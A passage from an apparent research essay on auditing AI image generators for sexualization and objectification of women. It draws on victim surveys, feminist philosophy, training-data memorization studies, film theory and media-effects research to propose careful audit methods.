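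An audit of edits should therefore record sexualization and unwanted uncovering as separate results. The original photograph shows what the woman had chosen to cover, which gives auditors a baseline for uncovering that ordinary audits lack. A coder can list the parts of her, including her hair, that were covered before the edit and visible after it. For the hijab edit, the coder would list the woman's hair, which mattered to her to keep covered. The list would be empty for an edit that leaves a swimmer in her swimsuit.

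### Men, women and the theory's asymmetry

Objectification theory assumes that women are the usual targets of objectification and that it harms them in ways men mostly escape. A survey led by RMIT University in Australia conflicts with the first assumption. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7% of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18. The rate was 10.2% among men and 3.8% among women.

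Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* and also found that men were more likely to report being victims. In the Australian survey of teenagers, girls experienced more online sexual victimization overall, but boys were more often the targets when AI was involved.

Studies of the pictures fit the conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that women and girls are the main targets. A study described in Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) found that explicit deepfake sites targeted women in EU parliaments far more often than their male colleagues.

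Both can be true, because surveys count people and the other studies mostly count content. At the RMIT rates, 1,000 men and 1,000 women would include 102 male and 38 female victims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two pictures of each male victim circulate and 40 of each female victim. There would then be 204 pictures of men and 1,520 of women. Women would appear in 88% of the pictures, although men would be 73% of the victims. The RMIT survey also counted threats to release a picture, which would not appear on a website.

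The survey relies on self-reports, and a woman can't report an edit she has never heard of. If private edits of women are common, the survey would miss many of them. PsyPost, in an article on a related paper about the people who make such images, warns that self-reports leave room for bias. Careless answers also matter more when an experience is rare. If 4% of men and only 1% of women ticked "yes" without reading the question, that alone would account for about half the gap.

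The survey supports the theory's second assumption better. Women reported more negative reactions than men, including fear for their safety, which Fredrickson and Roberts listed as a consequence of objectification. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* attributes this difference to sexual double standards, under which a fabricated picture can ruin a woman's reputation in a way it would not ruin a man's. But the comparison includes only people who said they were victims. If men also reported milder incidents that women would have dismissed, the men in the group would be less distressed on average even if the same incident hurt both sexes equally. Comparing men and women who had experienced the same form of abuse would help separate these explanations.

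In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2026) studied how onlookers judged the same incident. They showed each of 1,925 adults in the same three countries one nude picture of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man. Participants knew the picture was entirely AI-generated, but imagined that someone had used an "undressing" app to make it from a real person's clothed photograph and had then shared it. They then rated blame, responsibility and harm from 1 to 5.

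| Ratings for creating the picture | Average |
|---|---|
| Harm to a female victim | 4.17 |
| Harm to a male victim | 4.04 |
| Harm, as rated by women | 4.23 |
| Harm, as rated by men | 3.98 |
| Blame for a female victim | 2.35 |
| Blame for a male victim | 2.42 |

Participants thought women suffered more than men, but the difference was small, at about 0.17 standard deviations. The rater's own sex made almost twice as much difference as the victim's. Eaton and colleagues had predicted that people would blame women more, but found no significant difference. American participants saw less harm to the Black woman (3.78) than to the East Asian (4.05) or white woman (4.11), a wider gap than the one between the sexes.

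These ratings can't show whether women actually suffer more. Eaton and colleagues interpret them partly as a sign that people underestimate harm to men. That interpretation could fit objectification theory, which doesn't imply that men are immune. But an auditor should not cite onlookers' ratings as evidence of what victims feel. An audit of edits should therefore include men in its sample as possible victims, not just as a comparison group.

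### Testing edits without wronging anyone

The way Eaton and colleagues made and showed their pictures is a useful model for auditors. The researchers considered it unethical to use an undressing app, which is also illegal in some countries, so they hired a graphic designer to build the figures from AI-generated faces and bodies. The consent form told participants exactly what they would see, and the researchers gave them contact details for support services afterwards.

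The researchers also asked participants how old the figures looked. The white woman was judged the youngest, at 24.5 on average, but the menu of ages began at 18, so nobody could say a figure looked younger. An auditor who uses synthetic faces should include younger ages in the menu and discard any face that even a few people place near 18. Auditors should never use photographs of real minors.

Synthetic faces are the safer choice for most questions. If an auditor needs real photographs to check whether a system treats them differently from synthetic ones, the people in them should be adults who have agreed to the particular edits and systems. Agreeing to be photographed, or posting the photograph in public, does not count as agreeing to either. The auditor should not recruit students or employees who might find it hard to refuse, and should explain that a company may keep an uploaded photograph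 even if the participant later withdraws. Before seeing any results, participants can mark which changes they would regard as a violation, which gives the auditor a standard that measuring visible skin cannot provide.

An audit can use requests that don't mention clothes, such as "Change the background to a beach", so that any change in clothing comes from the system. Suppose average skin exposure rises from 0.10 to 0.21 in edits of women's photographs and from 0.08 to 0.12 in edits of men's. Comparing only the edited pictures gives a gap of 0.09, but 0.02 of that was already in the originals. The edits added 0.11 for women and 0.04 for men, a difference of 0.07.

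Auditors don't need to ask for nudity or try to get past a refusal. They can send each request once per photograph and use more photographs, instead of more attempts, to see how consistently the system behaves. Since refusals are data too, the record should distinguish several outcomes:

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| The system makes only the requested change | Success |
| The system also uncovers or reshapes the body | Which parts, and whether the participant had ruled that out |
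| The system refuses | The stated reason |
| The system refuses but offers another edit | Whether the alternative is itself revealing, like Grok's offer of underwear |
| The system returns the photograph unchanged | Failure, counted separately from refusals |

Even a harmless request can produce an explicit picture. With an open model on the auditor's own computer, a program can score each result and delete explicit ones before anyone sees them, keeping only the scores. With a commercial product, the picture may remain in the account's history, so before starting, the auditor has to find out how to delete it. A system that posts its results in public, as Grok did on X, is unsuitable for testing with real photographs. Auditors should also get legal advice first, because a research purpose may not exempt them from laws against making explicit pictures of real people.

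## Whether anyone is objectified when no real woman is depicted

When someone edits a colleague's photograph, the person wronged is clearly the colleague. Most pictures in an audit show synthetic figures who are not meant to be anyone real, so it is harder to say who is wronged, even if a generator draws a thousand women in low-cut tops at desks.

### The argument that nobody is objectified

The case against calling such pictures objectifying has three premises:

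1. To objectify is to treat someone who is not a thing as a thing.
2. A synthetic figure is not someone.
3. The synthetic figure is the only possible target of objectification in the picture.

If all three are true, the picture objectifies nobody.

The first premise follows the usual definition of objectification. The second is hard to deny, since a figure made of pixels has no feelings or plans. Together they show only that nobody objectifies the figure. The conclusion also depends on the third premise, that no one else could be the target. The main objections to that premise are that the target is someone else, such as women in general or the women in the training pictures.

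Ordinary usage of the word "objectification" doesn't settle whether anyone is objectified when an image depicts no real woman. Nussbaum (1995) noted in *Objectification* that people commonly use the word to criticize advertisements and films, but most of those showed real models and actors.

In *Harmful and Harmless Objectification and Pornography*, Vince (2021) draws a more helpful distinction between the model who posed for a picture and the woman the picture represents, who is like a character in a play. If a poster shows a woman driving a bus, the character is a driver even if the model has never driven. People who see an advertisement usually know nothing about how the photographer treated the model, so when they say it "objectifies women", they are judging how it presents the character.

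A generated picture of a woman depicts a character, but no real woman posed for it. If objectification requires mistreating a woman who posed, the third premise holds. If it can depend on the character depicted, a generated advertisement could objectify women in the same way as a photographed one.

### Nussbaum's seven features

Nussbaum defined her seven features of objectification as ways of treating a person, so none strictly applies to a synthetic figure. Treating the figure in most of these ways is simply accurate. Some of them could still apply to women as a group, depending on what the pictures show:

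| Feature | Treating a person as | The figure itself | Women as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | A tool | Accurate: a picture is a tool | Yes, if women appear to exist for other people's pleasure |
| Denial of autonomy | Unable to decide for herself | Accurate | Yes, if men regularly make the decisions |
| Inertness | Unable to act | Accurate | Yes, if women are passive where men are active |
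| Fungibility | Interchangeable with others | Accurate: a new seed replaces her | Yes, if varied requests return much the same woman |
| Violability | Lacking boundaries | Accurate: there are none to violate | Only if scenes treat a woman's boundaries as unimportant |
| Ownership | Something to buy or sell | Accurate of the file | Usually not: buying the file gives nobody a claim on a woman |
| Denial of subjectivity | Having no feelings that matter | Accurate | Yes, if scenes treat women's feelings as irrelevant |

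Ownership usually doesn't apply. Inertness is the easiest to test, because an auditor can record who acts in scenes with a man and a woman. Testing fungibility requires a comparison with men, because a generator that repeatedly draws the same woman may also do this with men. Autonomy and feelings are hard to judge from a still picture.

The philosopher Rae Langton added three features of objectification: reduction to body, reduction to appearance and silencing. The first two are close to what auditors measure through crops, clothing and poses. But a synthetic figure has only an appearance, so in one sense every generated person is "reduced to appearance", even a man in a raincoat reading a newspaper.

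The phrase is informative only when it describes the character. Suppose the prompt "a surgeon" produces two pictures. In one, a woman operates on a patient. In the other, a woman poses with a scalpel and an open blouse. Neither surgeon has a mind, but only the first picture gives the character a skill and a purpose. Silencing adds little for still pictures because nobody speaks in them.

Vince's definition is narrower than Nussbaum's list. It requires that a person be reduced to her body or appearance, which includes putting her body in the foreground and her other qualities in the background. It is easier to apply to a picture because an auditor doesn't have to show that anyone used the figure as a tool.

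### Using a picture as a woman

The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon described pornography as sex between "real men and unreal women" and claimed that through it "the human becomes a thing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*, Langton and the philosopher Melinda Vadas defended this claim in detail. If they are right, the objectification lies in how men use the picture, so it doesn't matter whether the woman in it exists.

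Vadas's argument, published in 2005, has five steps:

1. Sexual desire is an appetite, like thirst. A picture of water does not quench thirst, and a mere representation of a woman cannot satisfy sexual desire.
2. Pornography does satisfy that desire, so a man who uses it is not merely looking at a representation. He is using an object as a woman.
3. An object that people make for this role belongs, in a social sense, to the class of women.
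4. The class of women now includes things without minds, so being a woman no longer guarantees being a person.
5. The ability to consent is then no longer essential to being a woman, and consent becomes irrelevant to women's role in sex.

Langton had supported the third step in 1995 with the example of a paper gun, writing that if it can be used as a gun, it is a gun and not just a depiction of one. Vadas relied on MacKinnon's view that society defines "woman" partly by what men want sexually, but she did not think that women ought to fill a sexual role.

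Critics have attacked almost every step of this argument. A picture could help a man satisfy his desire without taking the place of a partner, just as a recipe helps a cook without being food. Using something in a role doesn't always give it that status, since a child can ride a broom as a horse without the broom becoming one. Even if some women were things, it wouldn't follow that people could treat all women as things. Oak trees and children are both living things, but the fact that people may cut down oak trees doesn't mean they may do the same to children.

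Another objection is especially damaging for anyone who wants to blame a particular generator. Vadas argues that women are no longer *necessarily* persons once such objects exist, but what is necessary does not depend on what anyone has made. If a picture could count as a woman, that was possible before anyone built an image generator, and it would still be possible if the generator were switched off.

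Jennifer Saul's 2006 revision avoids these problems by focusing on what the picture's user believes instead of what the picture becomes. In her version, using a picture as a woman means treating it as serving one of a woman's functions. A man who uses a picture as a woman for sexual satisfaction must therefore believe that satisfying men is one of women's functions, which means he views women as tools.

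But people can substitute an object for a person without believing that the person exists for that purpose. Engineers use crash-test dummies in place of drivers, but they do not think drivers exist to be crashed. Dummies and drivers share the capacity to be in a crash, but that capacity is not a driver's function. Saul's argument also depends on the user approving of the function that a society assigns to women. Someone can recognize such a function without approving of it, as a historian does when explaining that Victorian husbands expected obedience.

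Many users of pornography may well approve. If so, their approval would be enough to establish the objectification, without the argument about using pictures as women.

An auditor who relied on this reply would have to show that people use a generator's pictures for sexual satisfaction, and that those same people regard serving men sexually as a proper function of women. Requests and download counts could help show the first, but showing the second would require a study of users. The reply also fits most neutral prompts poorly. A manager who puts a generated picture of an office worker in a half-open blouse on a company website is not using the picture as a sexual partner.

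### A picture of no one in particular

Painters faced a version of this question long before image generators. Titian's *Venus of Urbino*, finished in the 1530s, shows a naked woman on a bed. Titian evidently used the same model in several other paintings, but Smarthistory's *A highly naturalistic, visual seduction* concludes that the picture more likely represents a generic ideal of beauty than a specific person. It belongs to a type of painting whose standard features include fair skin, loose blonde hair, a flirtatious glance and expensive jewellery.

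The philosopher A. W. Eaton (not the Eaton who led the survey of onlookers' judgments) argued that paintings of female nudes can affect women other than the model. As Lavallee (2016) summarizes the argument in *What's Wrong with the (White) Female Nude?*, the female nude in Western art is both generic and ideal, so when it presents its subject as a sexual object, that presentation applies to women in general. Eaton thought that the genre encourages people to find objectified women attractive, and that this undermines equality.

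The word "generic" fits a prompt such as "a woman" even better than it fits a painting, because Titian had a model in front of him and the prompt refers to no particular woman. But another seed with the same prompt might produce a woman in a thick jumper, so a claim about how a generator presents women in general has to rest on the pattern across many pictures.

As a test, Eaton also asked readers to imagine Ingres's *Turkish Bath*, a painting crowded with naked women, with men in their place, and expected the result to seem almost absurd (quoted in Art and Popular Culture's *Female nude*). This test, like Goffman's similar one for advertisements, can show that a convention applies only to women, but not whether it objectifies any real women.

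Vince tries to close that gap by arguing that if viewers of a picture of a woman then treat other women as more object-like because they share her gender, the figure must in some sense have represented women to those viewers. Vince doesn't specify when a picture represents women in general, but expects the conditions to be fairly loose, because advertising depends on people readily seeing themselves in strangers.

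Vince also does not decide whether such a picture is itself an act of objectification or only causes people to objectify women, arguing that any harm would need attention either way. But the answer determines what evidence an auditor has to collect. A sample of pictures could be enough if the picture itself objectifies women in general, but if it only leads people to objectify women, the auditor also has to study those people. Vince's explanation of how a figure represents women relies on how people respond, which favours the view that the picture causes objectification.

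Lavallee accepts that nudes in Western art are a problem for some women but denies that they are a problem for all women. In her view, Eaton bases the account of objectification on white women's experience and treats gender as the primary cause, although different kinds of bodies have been objectified in different ways.

When a prompt names no racial or ethnic group, image generators mostly depict light-skinned people, so results from the prompt "a woman" may be weak evidence of how a generator depicts Black or South Asian women. A claim about women in general also needs results from prompts that name different groups.

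An auditor can also test whether sexualization really attaches to the generic category. One prompt could be "a 45-year-old woman at a desk", and another could describe someone more particular, such as "a 45-year-old woman, an accountant, checking a tax return at a desk". Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the rates of sexualized pictures:

| Prompt | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Age and setting only | 14% | 2% |
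| Job and task added | 3% | 2% |

If the gap between how often the generator sexualizes women and men shrank from 12 percentage points to 1 when the prompt gave the woman something to do, that would be good evidence that the generator sexualizes women when it has little other information about them. This is close to what Eaton means by a generic figure. If the gap stayed at 12 points, sexualization would not depend on the figure being generic. In both cases, the auditor would still need evidence from viewers that they take the figures to represent real women.

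### Pictures that eroticize inequality

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Levy considered computer-generated pornography that appears to show children but involves no actual child, an extreme case of sexual pictures without a real subject. According to Benn's *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Levy objected that it harms women by sexualizing inequality. He was extending a feminist argument that ordinary pornography helps to maintain women's lower status by making it sexually exciting.

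In Levy's argument, the problem is the unequal relationship that the picture presents as exciting, so the argument applies even if both figures are synthetic. Benn notes Stephanie Patridge's criticism that Levy explains the wrong of child pornography only through its effect on women, and not as a wrong to children. This is a serious gap in an account of child pornography, but it matters less for pictures of adult women, because Levy's argument is already about harm to women.

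Levy's argument, however, is about eroticized inequality rather than objectification. A picture can eroticize inequality without reducing anyone to a body, for example if a fully clothed woman gazes adoringly at a man who is giving her orders. A picture can also reduce a woman to her body without showing an unequal relationship, for example if she is alone on a plain background and cropped from neck to thigh. An auditor who relies on Levy's argument should therefore describe the finding as eroticized inequality and report signs of objectification separately.

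A picture can also show inequality without making it exciting. A training slide about workplace harassment might show a manager staring at an assistant's chest so that employees will recognize the behaviour. A coder who records only the stare and the job titles would not distinguish this slide from a picture that makes the inequality exciting.

The evidence has to show that sexualization and inequality go together, not just that both are common. Suppose an auditor generates 200 scenes with a man and a woman, and coders record whether the woman has the lower status and, separately, whether the picture sexualizes her. The results, again invented, are:

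| The woman's position | Scenes | Sexualized | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than the man's | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Equal or higher | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| Total | 200 | 44 | 22% |

If status made no difference, about 18 of the 80 lower-status women (22%) would be sexualized, but 32 are. An audit that reported only that women were in the lower position in 40% of scenes and sexualized in 22% would not show this connection.

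The auditor should specify the roles in the prompts, because the generator might otherwise put its lower-status women in settings such as nightclubs, where revealing clothes are common for other reasons. "A female manager and her male assistant" and "a male manager and his female assistant" would be a suitable pair. If the generator sexualizes the female assistant more than the female manager, but does not sexualize the male assistant more than the male manager, lower status seems to make the generator more likely to sexualize women in particular. This would establish the pattern that Levy's argument depends on. Showing that the pattern harms women would still require evidence from outside the pictures.

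### Real women behind the pictures

The remaining reply is that real women are present in the pictures, because the generator was trained on photographs of them. Benn's article offers a way to judge this reply, although it is about consent to sexual images, not objectification.

Benn distinguishes consenting to an act from consenting to a picture of it. A couple who have sex in a rented flat have not agreed to be filmed by a hidden camera. Benn therefore argues that making a sexual picture of someone requires separate consent, even when the act never happened, as in a deepfake.

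According to Benn, a picture can be "of us" in two ways. It can be a likeness that people can identify us from, or it can have a material connection to us, as a photograph does because light from the person helped produce it. A blurred photograph of someone's feet is still a photograph of that person, even if nobody could recognize her.

Likeness alone may not make an image a depiction of a real woman. Benn uses an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a recognizable caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so it has not depicted him. If a generator that never trained on a picture of a particular woman produces an image that looks like her, the resemblance is similarly accidental. People could still mistake the image for a picture of her, which might cause her real trouble, but under Benn's argument it would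 not clearly depict her.

The material connection is the more difficult case because it can remain after editing. Photographers have retouched portraits since the 19th century, and a filtered photograph is still of its subject. But the connection can become too weak. Benn doubts that a woman's consent would be necessary if someone used a single pixel from a photograph of her to set the skin colour in a sexual picture.

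Most training pictures seem to fall near that limit. A model with a billion parameters, roughly the size of the first Stable Diffusion, stored at two bytes each, has an average of one byte per picture if it learned from two billion pictures. A single uncompressed colour pixel takes three. Benn leaves open where to draw the line. If training never broke the connection, anyone whose photograph was in the training data could object to any pornography the model produced. Hundreds of millions of people, including men, might then have a claim over the same picture of one woman, so it would be hard to say that the picture is of any of them.

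Models sometimes memorize particular pictures, and these are important exceptions to the average. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures from the training data of an early Stable Diffusion model and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption. The model reproduced 109 of the training pictures almost exactly, or about one in 3,200. More than half of the copies they extracted showed a recognizable person.

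The researchers chose the pictures that the model was most likely to have memorized, so copies are probably much rarer with ordinary prompts. The model is also old, and newer ones may memorize more or less. Duplicate training images make memorization more likely, so developers can reduce the risk by removing them. When a generator reproduces a training photograph of a woman, the woman depicted is real, and both of Benn's connections are present.

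The connection is also strong when a user trains an adapter on a few dozen photographs of one woman so that a generator will draw her. Benn's argument covers sexual pictures made this way, and may also cover those made without a photograph if the maker intended people to identify her. A woman who accepted a website's terms when she uploaded her holiday pictures has not consented to either kind of picture. Benn argues that such agreements are rarely well informed and that people cannot give a "blank cheque" for sexual images.

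An auditor who relied on this reply would have to connect particular outputs with particular people. If the training data is open, software can search it for near-copies of each generated picture and for matching faces. Face matches need a baseline, because in a collection of billions almost everyone resembles somebody. Suppose the software finds matches for 20 of 1,000 generated women. If it also finds matches for 18 of 1,000 real women who are not in the training data, the 20 matches are probably coincidences. If it finds matches for only 2 of those real women, the generator is probably copying some faces.

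The auditor would then have to check whether the matched pictures are sexualized, since a faithful copy of a passport photograph might violate someone's privacy without objectifying her. Outsiders usually cannot search a closed model's training data, so they can show that a picture looks like a real person but not that the generator was trained on her photographs.

### Objectification without harm

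Even if one of these replies succeeds, the pictures may be harmless. In *After Objectification*, Vince (2024) argues that objectification is not harmful in itself, defining harm as a setback to a basic interest, such as health, freedom from coercion or a tolerable social environment. For example, two adults who enjoy a one-night stand because they like each other's bodies are objectifying each other, but neither suffers such a setback.

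Nobody has to pose for a synthetic picture. Some of the oldest objections to pornography concern the coercion and abuse of performers, and a generator can produce a sexual picture without putting anyone through that. This is a benefit, but not necessarily for every performer, because someone who chose the work may lose income to a generator trained partly on pictures of her.

Synthetic pictures might also fail to satisfy the most harmful kind of demand. The 2013 essay *Objectification: A 21st Century Reassessment* observed that free naked pictures of consenting women were already easy to find, yet demand remained strong for pictures made against women's will. The lack of consent seemed to be part of the attraction, and people drawn to it would find an invented woman a poor substitute for a real one who objects.

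Vince explains the common belief that objectification is always harmful by pointing to three things that often accompany it. One is a violation of consent, which applies only when a picture involves a real person, because a synthetic figure cannot give or refuse consent. Another is oppression, as when a picture relies on or reinforces a demeaning stereotype. A generator could do this without depicting anyone real, for example by sexualizing women of one nationality far more than others.

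The third is what Vince calls "context-creeping", in which sexual objectification regularly appears outside sexual contexts. One of Vince's examples is a clothing advertisement that centred on a woman's crotch, with the words "now open". Each such picture might be harmless alone, but Vince argues that together they reinforce the myth that women are always sexually available, rather than only when they want to be.

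If Vince is right, auditors should worry less about a generator that produces an erotic picture of an invented adult when a user requests one than about a generator that adds cleavage when a user asks for "a woman waiting for a bus." Only the first user has chosen a sexual context. To show context-creeping, an auditor would need to find that a generator sexualizes women across many ordinary settings, and that such pictures are common where people don't expect sexual content, such as on company websites and in schoolbooks. Whether these pictures strengthen the myth depends on the people who see them.

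## Who the viewer is and whether synthetic pictures affect real women

A picture of an invented woman can affect real women only if somebody sees it. In objectification theory, the viewer might be someone who comes to treat women as bodies, or a woman who learns to see her own body as an observer would. The viewers of a generated picture are often harder to identify than those of a film or an advertisement, and some of the pictures in an audit have no viewers at all.

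### Who looks at a generated picture

In her 1975 essay *Visual Pleasure and Narrative Cinema*, the film theorist Laura Mulvey distinguished three looks: the camera recording the scene, the audience watching the finished film, and the characters looking at one another. She argued that conventional films make the audience forget the camera and their own watching, so that they see the woman on the screen through the male hero's eyes. When a showgirl performs, for example, the men in the story and the audience watch her at the same moment. Mulvey used the term "to-be-looked-at-ness" for the way such films style women for visual and erotic effect.

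She explained the appeal of these films with Freud's psychoanalysis, but an auditor can use her three looks without accepting Freud.

The looks that characters give each other are much the same in a generated picture as in a film, because they were always partly fictional. An actor who seems to stare at a woman may have been looking at a mark on the wall.

The camera's look is more puzzling, since a generated picture is made without a camera or a real scene. If a generator draws a woman from knee height with her hips in the centre, the viewpoint comes from patterns in the training pictures, whose photographers chose where to stand. An auditor can still record the viewpoint and the crop, but can't attribute them to one photographer's intentions.

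The audience has changed most since Mulvey wrote about people watching films that a studio had already finished. Someone using an image generator asks for a picture, may reject several versions, and is often the only person who sees the result, so the user is partly director and partly audience. Earlier viewers may also have influenced the picture, if the developer trained a reward model on their choices.

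Unlike a user who requests an erotic picture, a teacher who asks for "a woman giving a lecture" to illustrate her own slides hasn't chosen to look at the woman sexually. If the lecturer in the picture has a plunging neckline, its first viewer is a woman who didn't ask for that. According to objectification theory, she could learn from the picture to see herself as a body.

Calling her look a "male gaze" would be odd. In *Freud, Hollywood and the male gaze* (2024), Mulvey explains that a film's framing, lighting and camera angles produced a way of seeing that spectators of either sex could not avoid. She also complains that "male gaze" has become a cliché. Auditors can avoid the problem by describing what they measured, such as a low viewpoint or one figure staring at another, and stating separately who the viewers were.

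### Scores and pictures without viewers

An NSFW classifier is not another viewer. It calculates a number from pixels and has no purpose of its own that the body in the picture could serve, whereas a person's gaze can express how they value someone else. People labelled its training examples, so its score may help predict how other people would see the picture, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that anyone has looked at the figure sexually.

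A score can still affect a real woman if a decision depends on it. Suppose a social network hides photographs that score above a certain level. A woman who posts there might check her clothes and pose before each photograph, much as she would if she expected a person to judge them. She would be anticipating the network's decision, which an invented woman can't do, and the theory allows for an observer whom a woman only imagines.

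Many audit pictures never reach a viewer. If a program scores the pictures and the auditor then deletes them, they can't have changed how anyone sees women. They are useful only as a sample of what the same system gives its users. When people code the pictures, they are viewers, but there are few of them, they know what to expect, and the auditor has asked them to inspect bodies.

The share of a generator's pictures that are sexualized can also differ greatly from the share of views that go to sexualized pictures. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures of women at work, and 140 of them, or 14%, are sexualized. Users publish ten, including one sexualized picture. If that picture gets 20,000 views and the other nine get 2,000 each, it accounts for 53% of the 38,000 views. If it had not been published, the share would be zero. Estimating the effect on the public therefore requires information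 about what users publish and how many people see it, which outside auditors rarely have.

### What is known from ordinary media

*Sexualizing Media Use and Self-Objectification*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Karsay, Knoll and Matthes, provides the broadest evidence on viewers. It combined 261 results from 50 independent studies with 15,100 participants in total. People who used or saw more sexualizing media self-objectified more, with an average correlation of 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.23).

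That is a small to moderate relationship, with media use accounting for about 4% of the variation in self-objectification (0.19² = 0.036). If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 56% of people with above-median media use would also be above the median in self-objectification, compared with 44% of people with below-median use.

Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, which can inflate the average effect. Karsay and colleagues calculated that it would take 7,816 missing studies with no effect to make their result statistically insignificant, but far fewer could make the effect much smaller. If only the striking small studies were published, small studies would report larger effects than big ones, so comparing the two is a more informative check. A plot of the results showed a slight gap where small studies with weak effects should have been, but a formal test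 found no significant asymmetry (p = 0.33).

General media use, such as time spent watching television or using social networks, had about the same relationship with self-objectification as sexualizing media did, which makes it harder to blame sexualized pictures in particular. Karsay and colleagues suggest that sexualizing content may be so widespread that general use includes plenty of it, and that many surveys measured media use crudely.

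The results for general media all came from surveys, because the meta-analysis left out experiments that showed people only general content. Surveys could show a link because people who already worry about their looks spend more time on social media. For sexualized pictures, the experiments are better evidence than the surveys because the researchers decided who saw what. The average effect in the experiments was similar to that in the surveys.

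These studies also measure something narrower than the theory's concept of self-objectification. Many of the experiments ask people to complete up to 20 sentences beginning "I am" and count the answers about appearance. A woman who writes "I am a nurse", "I am tired" and "I am fat" scores 1. Kahalon and colleagues point out that this test and the two other common measures capture preoccupation with appearance but largely miss two other parts of the definition, seeing oneself from outside and seeing oneself as an object.

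Direct tests of those two parts have given mixed results. In one experiment, women drew a letter E on their own foreheads. Women wearing swimsuits were the least likely to draw it so that an observer could read it, although someone thinking about how she looks to others might be expected to draw it that way. In another, women who remembered being sexually objectified rated themselves as less warm and competent, but more moral, than other women did. Two more experiments found no effect on how women rated their own competence or warmth.

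A rise in thoughts about appearance does not establish that a woman is worse off. For *Brains over beauty*, Zola and Engeln asked 407 college women, in three groups, to do sums in their heads, such as 46 plus 38. They filmed two of the groups from the neck down and told one of these that men would later evaluate the videos for a study of dating. Both filmed groups self-objectified moderately more than the unfilmed group, but they were no slower or less accurate, their moods were no worse, and they were no less satisfied with their bodies.

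Zola and Engeln preregistered their experiment, which was much larger than most earlier ones. They judged that eight of the eleven previous experiments on objectification and mental performance were probably too small to detect the effects they tested for. The best known of them, in which women took a mathematics test in a swimsuit or a sweater, had a p-value of 0.056 for the difference in women's scores. The new result is good evidence against a large, immediate effect on concentration. It provides little evidence about whether shame and anxiety build up over years, which is the main concern of objectification theory.

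Pictures of bodies do not always increase self-objectification. In *Empowerment or Pressure?*, Krizova, Kvardova and Machackova (2026) showed 158 young women ten Instagram posts that promoted acceptance of all body types. One group saw only the text, and the other saw the same text with photographs of women who were partly undressed or wore tight clothes. The group that saw the photographs did not self-objectify more than the group that saw only the text.

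More than half of the participants scored zero on the "I am" test, so it distinguished poorly between them. Both groups had also just read messages about bodies, which may have made everyone think about appearance. Still, this preregistered result is another reason not to treat visible skin as a measure of harm.

### Figures that viewers know are not real

Most of this research used pictures of real people. The main exception is research on the avatars that players control in games, which, like the women in generated pictures, are not real people. The meta-analysis included four experiments with sexualized avatars. Three tested women aged about 20, and the fourth tested 75 adolescents with an average age of 13. All four found that playing as a sexualized character increased self-objectification, with correlations of about 0.3. In the adolescents, the effect did not depend on gender.

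These results show that a depicted figure doesn't have to be real to affect a player's view of herself. But the experiments were small, with at most 87 participants each, and their results are suspiciously similar. Chance would normally spread the results of studies this size by about 0.11 on either side of the true value, but these four are within 0.03 of one another. That could be luck, or researchers may not have published weaker results, since a correlation must be about 0.22 to reach significance in a study of 80 people.

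An avatar also differs from a picture in that a player controls it and may think of its body as her own while she plays. Karsay and colleagues suggest this involvement could explain why games had stronger effects than television. Someone who glances at a generated picture on a company's website has no such involvement.

*Filtering Trust* (2026) used pictures closer to those in an audit. In this experiment, 296 women who regularly used social media viewed and rated ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female content creators. The researchers told only a randomly chosen group about AI's role in the pictures. Women in both groups became less satisfied with their own bodies on two measures, and the drop did not differ significantly between the groups. The informed group lost more trust in technology.

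Every woman saw generated pictures of attractive women, so the experiment can't establish that those pictures caused the fall in satisfaction. Rating photographs of other women, or answering the same questions about their bodies twice, might have had the same effect. A third group that rated landscapes would have helped, as would a group that rated photographs of real influencers.

The comparison between informed and uninformed women is more reliable because they were randomly assigned to their groups. With about 148 women in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between the groups' changes (2.8 × √(2/148) = 0.33). It therefore provides evidence against a large benefit from disclosure, but a small one is still possible. The experiment also measured body satisfaction, which is related to self-objectification but not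 the same, since a woman can be preoccupied with her looks and still be pleased with them.

Brooke Bennett, who directs a body image laboratory at Clemson University, suggested in Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) why a woman might compare herself with someone she knows does not exist. The woman may know that a picture is AI-generated but believe that others don't, and so think that "people are going to expect me to look like that too". This fits objectification theory well, because she fears other people's judgment, and she can't learn what they believe from a label on her own screen.

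Research on retouched photographs has produced similar findings. York University's *Some disclaimers may even harm at-risk women* describes a review of 15 experiments that compared viewers who saw a disclaimer with viewers who did not. The disclaimers did not reduce the damage to body satisfaction in 11 experiments, reduced it in three, and made it worse in one. Some labels harmed women who were already very dissatisfied with their bodies. Women who already restricted their eating ate less after seeing a model with a warning label than after seeing her without one. TBS Education's *Knowing that thin ideal models have been airbrushed does not protect women* reports a similar conclusion from 2016 work by Borau and Nepomuceno.

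Viewers can still compare themselves with a real woman when a label says her photo was retouched, so a label saying that the woman never existed could in principle work better. The few other studies of synthetic people offer little evidence that it does. Popa, in a master's thesis, found that very humanlike virtual influencers (invented characters with social media accounts) lowered women's satisfaction with their own appearance, and that a disclaimer did not weaken the effect. Kaplan (2025), in *Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students*, found no significant effect of AI images among 125 students, but each condition had few participants.

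Women also seem able to feel attached to a character they believe is virtual. MediaCat's *Study* describes an experiment in which 185 young women followed either a "human" or a "virtual" influencer. The researchers used the same profile for both, but for the virtual influencer they applied a cartoon filter to the photographs and added hashtags identifying her as virtual. The two groups formed similar one-sided bonds with the influencer they followed.

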